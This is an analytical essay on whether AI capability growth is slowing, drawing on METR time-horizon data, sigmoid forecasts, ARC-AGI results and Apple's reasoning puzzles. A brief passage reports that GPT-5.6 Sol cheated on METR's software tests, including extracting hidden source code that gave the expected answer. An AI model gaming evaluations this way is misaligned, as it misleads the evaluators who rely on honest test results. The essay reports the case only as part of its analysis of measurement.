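| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 to 3.5 hours on the 2026 suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
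| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a newer suite |

Growth has been faster since 2024. METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR little with which to set an upper limit. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR marks any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

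METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats attempts that involve cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

METR replaced the suite in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The working-week figure for Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months come from The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).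 The tasks and the models both changed, so the increase in doubling time from 89 days to about 3.6 months isn't evidence of a slowdown.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Suppose the time horizon H follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling K:

H = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

In this formula t is the date, r is the initial growth rate, and m is the date when H reaches half of K. Long before m, the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = Ke^(r(t − m)).

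If x = e^(r(t − m)), the exponential is E = Kx and the logistic curve is H = Kx/(1 + x), so H/E = 1/(1 + x). The logistic curve's fractional shortfall below the exponential is 1 − H/E = x/(1 + x), which equals H/K, the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is therefore 10% below its initial exponential, and one at half its ceiling is 50% below.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the fraction H/K, from r to r(1 − H/K), where H is the horizon and K is its ceiling. If a horizon initially doubles every four months, it still doubles about every four and a half months when it has reached a tenth of its ceiling. The logistic curve's shortfall from an exponential can also be measured as a delay, the extra time it takes to reach a given level.

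| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Delay, if the initial doubling time is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 days |
| 10% | 10% | 18 days |
| 25% | 25% | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | 4 months |
| 90% | 90% | 13 months |

An 18-day delay is too small to notice among models that come out at irregular intervals, and it is much smaller than the measurement error. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. If GPT-5 had been at a tenth of the ceiling, the exponential would have been at 238 minutes on the same date, well inside the interval. The exponential would have been above 480 minutes only if GPT-5 had been past 55% of the ceiling.

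Combining several models only partly reduces the error, because recent models get their scores from the same few long tasks. A mistake in the human times for those tasks shifts all of these models together, and a bend would appear among them. The analyst also has to estimate r from the same data, and a slightly lower r can hide a slight bend.

METR fits an exponential to capability over time. A logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits equally well, so METR isn't quite right to say that a logistic fits poorly because growth shows no sign of slowing. METR makes a stronger point when it adds that, with only the left side of the curve available, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Any estimate of when growth will slow has to come from knowledge of the inputs or from a rule of thumb such as Lindy's law.

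There would be some warning before the midpoint, because in the table a horizon takes about 13 months to grow from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it, and the shortfall grows throughout. But in the first of those months, a forecaster could correctly report no sign of a ceiling in the data even though the midpoint was a year away.

### A curve that turned in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the midpoint had already passed. They fitted a single sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to METR's results for 15 models that had led the field at release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month than the month before, was 6 June 2025. METR had reported that the midpoint of its own sigmoid was far in the future.

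Much of the disagreement comes from fitting the curves on different scales. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the true value counts as the same size of error for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues fitted their single sigmoid to the horizon itself, so only the absolute size of an error matters.

A fit in minutes can almost ignore everything before 2024, so the last few models determine the result. A rough reconstruction shows how large this effect is. A sigmoid that has its inflection point in June 2025, has a ceiling of 200 minutes and passes through o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 gives about 25 seconds for GPT-4, whose measured value was 4 minutes. The curve is wrong by a factor of nearly ten, but a fit in minutes penalises this 3.6-minute error no more than an error of the same size on GPT-5.

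The sigmoid fitted much better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But METR hadn't chosen its line to minimise that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Logarithms suit these data better, because the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. GPT-5's interval runs from about half to about twice the estimate, and nobody could measure a 12-hour horizon to within the few minutes of error typical for GPT-4. But a logarithmic fit gives models from 2019 to 2022 as much weight as recent ones, which can hide a recent change in the growth rate. METR avoided this by starting a logarithmic fit in 2024, and found that growth had become faster.

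### Multiplying sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. They treat capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which grows quickly when it is new and then levels off. In their fit to METR's data, the base model's growth began to slow on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They projected that growth from reasoning training would begin to slow on 6 June 2026, and that progress would then flatten without another breakthrough.

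They prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which k identical sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points are multiplied together. The product grows exponentially before the first turning point, rises at a declining growth rate between the first and the last, and then levels off.

The growth rate of a curve is the slope of its logarithm. For a single sigmoid σ in the theorem, this rate is 1 − σ, which falls from 1 to 0 as σ rises from 0 to 1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth rate of a product of k sigmoids is k minus the sum of the sigmoids. This rate always declines because every sigmoid keeps rising. With three widely spaced sigmoids, it drops from about 3 to 2, then to 1, then to 0.

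On a logarithmic chart, such a product bends downwards throughout, so it can't account for METR's data, in which growth sped up after 2024. The theorem also undermines a common explanation for long exponential trends, that one technology takes over as another matures. If the technologies' effects multiply together and all of them have been growing from the beginning, total growth slows as each one matures.

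The regression that Ge and colleagues actually fitted does allow a speed-up, because reasoning enters it in a different way:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1 and has no effect. For a reasoning model, the bracket can grow from about 1 to 1 + γ₂. The example below uses an invented γ₂ of 20 and equal time steps.

| Reasoning, as a share of its ceiling | Value of the bracket | Growth since the step before |
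|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | |
| 10% | 3 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 11 | 3.7 times |
| 90% | 19 | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 20.8 | 1.1 times |

The contribution of reasoning accelerates before it slows, so total capability can accelerate too. To keep an exponential going in this way, developers need a supply of new components whose contributions start small and then grow.

The main dispute is over whether the supply of new components will continue, and METR's chart doesn't show whether it will. Ge and colleagues leave the question to experts in the field. They call a new component a "breakthrough", but reasoning came out of developers' ordinary work. If more such additions follow, the design as a whole isn't at a local maximum, even if every component has a ceiling.

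### The forecasts against later models

A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the June 2025 forecast can be checked against the leading models around that date. In the figures collected by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, these were o3, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes. The single sigmoid therefore implied a ceiling between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

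METR had already measured a longer horizon before the paper appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured it on the same suite as the data Ge and colleagues used, but their 15 models didn't include it. This single result is weak evidence because its interval is so wide that METR dismissed the upper end, above 20 hours, as probably noise.

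Later models are further above the ceiling, but METR measured them on a different suite. When METR changed suites in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most new values fell within the old intervals, but GPT-5 rose 56%, from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the implied ceiling by the same percentage gives about 4.8 to 5.7 hours. Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was more than twice as high, and Mythos Preview about three times, so the single sigmoid was wrong. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to about a fifth, which is too little to change this conclusion.

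The forecast with two components was also too low, but by somewhat less than the one with a plateau, because it stayed close to METR's old trend until 3 July 2026 and then fell below it. Starting from GPT-5's original 137 minutes and doubling every seven months, the old trend reaches about 8 hours in September 2026, or about 13 with the same 56% adjustment. Astra's horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, is three times the adjusted figure.

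The result doesn't rule out a bend in mid-2026. The reasoning curve might have a higher ceiling than Ge and colleagues estimated and still have bent in June, and a few months of data on a new suite are too little to tell. They could also say that a new breakthrough had arrived, since they predicted a plateau only if none did. That makes the forecast hard to refute, although nothing released in 2026 separated old models from new ones as clearly as reasoning did.

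They were more cautious than the forecasts suggest. They evaluated all their curves on the same data they fitted them to, using more parameters than METR did, and they say the assumption that components multiply still needs testing. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show that such forecasts are fragile. Later data support that point, since METR's seven-month trend also failed.

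### Horizons at 80% success

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27. Late in 2025, the 80% horizon also seemed to have reached a ceiling, as we would expect if Marcus was right that language models have a limit on reliability. But in Naam's version of METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, about nine times that of Opus 4.5. The change of suite could explain only a small part of that increase.

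METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the estimate. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons. That is a reasonable guess, but it leaves Marcus's objection untested.

The gap between the two levels is wider in data from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed its research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks completed rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours.

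METR's formula can turn those figures into rough horizons if each group of tasks is assigned a single length in the middle of its range. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to about 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the task lengths OpenAI reported. Still, it shows that the same results can support both a claim of rapid growth and a claim of near stagnation.

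A low 80% horizon might also reflect the tasks themselves. If 15% of requests are ambiguous or impossible, even a perfect model can't succeed more than 85% of the time, and its 80% horizon will look poor. After allowing for such requests and for faulty tools, Naam still estimated the 80% horizon at only about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine inside Google. The horizon also depends on the mix of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The company's researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

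### Equal multiples and unequal difficulty

When time horizons follow an exponential trend, they multiply by the same factor in each period. Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings of the horizon are not always equal steps in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI from the successes and failures of 26 models. METR's method assumes that this difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a curve that could bend. It was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere the curve was close to a straight line.

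Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The flexible line also predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than the straight line did. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-generation models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, both methods gave almost the same curves.

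Nguyen and Fithian's other main result is evidence that the speed-up after 2024 was not just an effect of models crossing the flat stretch. Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight line had in effect averaged over the flat stretch, so its horizons track ability even where they are poor estimates of time. The acceleration is a real feature of the test results, though the minutes attached to it in the GPT-4 period are doubtful.

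Nobody knows how quickly tasks get harder for AI as they take humans longer, beyond the 30 hours or so that the 2026 suite covered. The estimate that Astra has a horizon of a working week depends on tasks in this range. If difficulty rises steeply between a day and a month, horizons will stall even though ability keeps improving at the same pace. If difficulty is flat there, horizons will jump with hardly any gain in ability. A stall could therefore come from the choice of tasks, and someone who saw only the horizons might mistake it for the limit of an approach.

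### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the ECI, combines results from many benchmarks and does not use the time humans take on tasks. It uses the same family of statistical methods that Nguyen and Fithian used, so a model gets more credit for doing well on benchmarks where other models do poorly. The scores have no natural unit. GPT-4 scored about 126 and Astra about 167.

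Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This estimate uses a much broader set of tests than METR's and supports METR's finding of faster growth. The speedup is consistent with reasoning adding a new component in 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September, so either something else contributed or the date of the change is imprecise.

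The index has not slowed, though it should have if reasoning had been near its ceiling by 2026. Epoch AI later estimated its rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

ECI and METR's time horizon imply similar rates of progress, although ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, close to what METR reports. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends as much on the unit as on the progress itself. A steady trend in either measure doesn't show whether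 returns to resources are diminishing. A change in the trend is more informative because it shows up in both units.

Anthropic's internal index has changed slope more sharply. METR examined the company's data from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays its report. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and then, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

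All these measures rely mostly on tasks with clear answers, but the November METR update included some without them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because there is no quick way to check an attempt. A combined index could hide a limit on performance in this kind of work, just as a single test score can hide one on unfamiliar questions.

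### What a date axis leaves out

A steady rise in capability over time can hide steeply diminishing returns if developers keep increasing their inputs. Suppose an index gains five points each time compute doubles, and compute doubles every six months. The index then rises in a straight line, by ten points a year. But a developer who starts with one unit of compute has to add 3 units in the first year, 12 in the second and 48 in the third, so each point takes 16 times as much added compute in the third year as in the first. If compute then doubles only once a year, the index gains only five points a year, even though the design and the gain per doubling haven't changed.

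Information about inputs makes the chart much more useful. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If so, the company was finding better designs more quickly than before, which it couldn't have done at a local maximum. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

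Total capability can also keep rising after one component has stopped improving. Ge and colleagues' base curve began to flatten in November 2024. If they are right, pretraining and related methods have contributed less and less since then, while the total kept rising. The date is doubtful, however, because nearly all the later models in their data were reasoning models, so their evidence about models without reasoning ends at about the point where they place the slowdown. After that, the regression fits almost equally well whether a gain is attributed to a better base model or to better reasoning.

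METR's chart can't show whether the base model has hit a ceiling. Developers could test for one by running every new model on the same tasks with and without reasoning. If the scores without reasoning flattened while the scores with reasoning kept rising, that would be a sign of a ceiling.

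## Tests built to expose a limit

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, comes close to that comparison, because people have run language models on it since 2020, at first without reasoning and later with it. Tests of this kind start when a critic argues that the current approach can't do some task. Researchers then run successive generations of models on that task. If the critic is right, scores stay flat while developers add resources. If scores rise, either the critic was wrong or the models found another way to get the answers.

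A low score on a new test is weak evidence of a limit, because people build such tests to be hard for existing models. How the score changes afterwards is more informative.

### Pretrained models on ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper that introduces the third version of the test and reviews the first two.

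ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-3, by the estimate Ord used. Over the same years, language models became much better at exams and programming. In a 2020 competition, a simple program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had solved about 20% of the puzzles.

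However, scores near zero can hide progress. Suppose a puzzle requires ten correct inferences in a row. A model that gets each one right half the time solves 0.1% of such puzzles. At 70% accuracy per inference it solves 2.8%, and at 90% it solves 35%. If a model improved steadily, its score could therefore stay near zero for years and then rise sharply. This probably doesn't fully explain the results on ARC-AGI-1, because *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models, answering without extended reasoning, still did poorly on it in March 2026.

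In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI with six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. The extra compute roughly halved the errors but raised the cost from $26 a puzzle to $4,560, while people charged about $5. So o3 removed one limit, but its returns from extra compute diminished steeply.

Chollet concluded that nobody could have got these results by putting more compute into GPT-4, and that "further progress is about new ideas". He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, using another model to judge which were promising. But OpenAI had trained the o3 that ARC Prize tested on 75% of the public training puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training, so reasoning may explain only part of the gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

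### A ceiling, a neighbouring design or a new approach

ARC-AGI-1 is good evidence of a practical ceiling for pretrained networks that answer at once. Their score hardly moved over a hundredfold increase in compute while other skills improved, and it was still poor two years after GPT-4o. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems would also lead us to expect this for puzzles that need many dependent steps, although nobody has proved that ARC puzzles need more steps than one pass allows.

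If "the approach" means language models in general, developers removed the ceiling by moving to a similar design, the same kind of network with reasoning added. *ARC-AGI-3* traces the change from outside researchers' chain-of-thought experiments on GPT-3, through an internal project at OpenAI, to o1. The paper calls reasoning a second scaling paradigm, and Chollet described o3 as a breakthrough, but an important change can still be easy to reach from the existing design.

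Test-time training also raised scores. In this method, a model adjusts its weights on the examples in a puzzle before answering. Entrants used it in a 2024 competition, where the best verified entry scored 53.5% on the private puzzles. If language models had been at a local maximum, it would be surprising for both reasoning and test-time training to produce large gains in the same year.

### Training on similar puzzles

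The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but used rules with more steps, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30% on it even with a lot of compute. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

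These scores may overstate how well models handle unfamiliar problems. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles will be very different from anything in training. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering for the colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but we can't tell from it how much the data helped.

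In an invented example, a model solves 95% of puzzles that resemble its training data and 10% of those that don't. If the training data cover a fifth of the hidden test puzzles, the model scores 27%. If they cover nine-tenths, it scores 86.5%, although it is no better at unfamiliar puzzles. A rising score could therefore hide a real limit on the model's ability to adapt to new problems.

### Two scores for one model

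For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation designed 135 small games and deliberately made the private ones different from the 25 public ones. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the model took, then squares the result, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and one that needs five times as many earns 4%. The foundation stops any attempt that goes beyond five times the human number, so a model that improved from 20 times to six times would score zero both times.

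ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8% about three months later, which Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called both scandalously bad and scandalously good. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. If models had a ceiling below 1% in March, they passed it in less than six months.

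Part of that early flatness came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) explains that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted the settings as fair because they weren't made for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

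The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games, which developers can't see in advance.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
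|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's 7.8%, since all three models used the same minimal interface. With that interface, a model has to decide what to write down for itself while it learns a game, so it can lose points through poor notes as well as poor understanding. The 99.9% shows that Astra can learn almost all of the games when it keeps its own working memory, so the 37 points it lost with the minimal interface weren't due to a limit on what it could work out. The 99.9% doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of models tested without that help, but much of the press compared it with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW, which admitted the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the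 model*.

Scores level off in both columns, for different reasons. On the standard harness, the gains from medium effort upwards are 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models get more time to think. Someone who varied only reasoning effort might estimate a ceiling not far above 63%, but changing the memory settings raised Astra's score to 98.6% at the same effort, for about a third less money. The Provider Adapter scores are flat because hardly any games were left to solve.

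Training on similar games may explain some of the rise here too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less common way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the results fit training on that genre of game, according to The Decoder, while the foundation credits better reasoning.

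On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. It may be very good at learning new games, or it may have already practised thousands of similar ones, and its efficiency can't show which.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim of a limit on reasoning models came from six researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder a step at a time:

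- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checkers Jumping.** Two rows of n pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless his or her own agent is there.
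- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did well on small puzzles but worse as the puzzles grew, until their accuracy fell to about zero. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell that low at around eight disks, which take at least 255 moves to solve. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

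*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised two main objections. First, listing the moves for Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens per move, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could produce. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted failure on those puzzles against the models. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

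The second objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger River Crossing puzzles. The first objection, about the token limit, explains little of the collapse. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before reaching the limit. He suggests that they stopped early, but Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the models made their first wrong move at about move 40. Apple was testing whether the models could carry out the program's steps, which is a different skill from writing the program.

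Later experiments confirmed one of the results and overturned another. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. It still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and found that more pairs didn't necessarily make a puzzle harder. The model reliably managed 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

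The collapse is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because Apple made the task harder without changing the models. By the formula that Sinha and colleagues used for long tasks, a system that makes a mistake on 1% of moves will solve the puzzle 53% of the time with six disks, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Accuracy collapses even though the error rate per move stays the same. To find a ceiling, researchers would have to check whether the collapse still happens at the same puzzle size when developers add resources or make ordinary changes.

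*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves, about the length of a 20-disk puzzle, without an error. The system uses a separate model call for every move, takes votes among the answers and discards suspicious ones. The limit Apple found was therefore on carrying out a long procedure in one go.

Checkers Jumping was harder to fix. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. On Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini made mistakes on at most 8% of attempts at any step. On large Checkers puzzles, it made almost no mistakes on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

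Voting reduces errors of the first kind but makes the second kind more common. If there are two possible answers and each vote is right 92% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes is wrong about once in 12,000 steps. If each vote is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time. In that case, using more compute for voting would make accuracy plateau or even decline.

Pushkin and Abbé got past some of these steps by having the model work out the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, so that a bad move could become apparent from its consequences. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces a side, which take 195 moves, whereas the one-move method failed beyond 11 pieces a side. They also found that different models struggled with largely different steps. If language models shared a barrier on this puzzle, they should have struggled with mostly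 the same steps.

Apple's experiment found a real weakness in the models of early 2025. The later work suggests that the weakness is in how those models carry out long procedures, a fault developers can reduce by changing the software around the models.

### Faulty questions and full marks

Mistakes in a test can also put a ceiling on scores, as impossible requests do in data from real work. They barely lower a weak model's score, because it would have missed most of those questions anyway, but they account for a growing share of errors as models improve. Scores then level off near the top, just as they would if the models had reached their own limit.

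FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had a serious version of this problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Not every error would make the test reject a right answer, but a model's score on the old set could have levelled off far below 100%. Astra scored 97.6% in September on the 43 corrected problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. The best score on the original 50 problems was about 5% when the tier was new, in July 2025. Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated, as even a model much better at mathematics than Astra could score only a couple of points higher.

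Flaws in SWE-bench Verified pushed scores both down and up. The benchmark has 500 real programming problems, and a model passes if its code satisfies automatic tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject some correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem as described might score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that had memorized the expected solution could pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail, so progress above 84% might reflect memorization more than skill.

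### Skills that might be flat in 2026

If models stayed flat at one skill over a large increase in resources while improving at others, that would be good evidence of a ceiling. The questions would have to be sound and unlike the training data, the scores would have to be well away from 0% and 100%, and the harness would have to let the model use what it has learned. Even then, the ceiling would apply only to the design tested, and ordinary changes might raise it.

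The results of base models on ARC-AGI-1 come closest to showing a limit, although their scores were near zero and developers have already found a way around the limit. The candidate examples from systems people use now are much weaker.

Some of these tests measure theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two of them, ToMBench and ToMATO. On harder questions, long reasoning could even make models perform worse. But these experiments varied only inference compute. A question about who saw a ball being moved may not need much thought, so a larger or better-trained model could still do better even if longer reasoning doesn't help.

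*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-trained models on six tests. The reasoning models were more accurate on four, but the ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, with 58.4%. This is closer to the pattern that would indicate a limit, because one skill failed to improve while others did, and the score was in the middle of the range. However, the comparison covers a single change in training rather than a series of increasingly large models. The difference also came mainly from how well models recovered after a mistake, which developers can train them to do better.

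*ARC-AGI-3* suggests a firmer limit, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model knows enough about it and something can tell the model exactly whether an answer is correct. If so, scores should stay low on work that nobody can check automatically, however much compute developers add. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by the models it tested were useful, which fits this prediction, but the result comes from a single round of tests. METR could find out whether the skill is flat or only started low by giving the same assignment to the next few generations of models, with judges who don't know which model produced each design.

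## Spending, prices and scarce inputs

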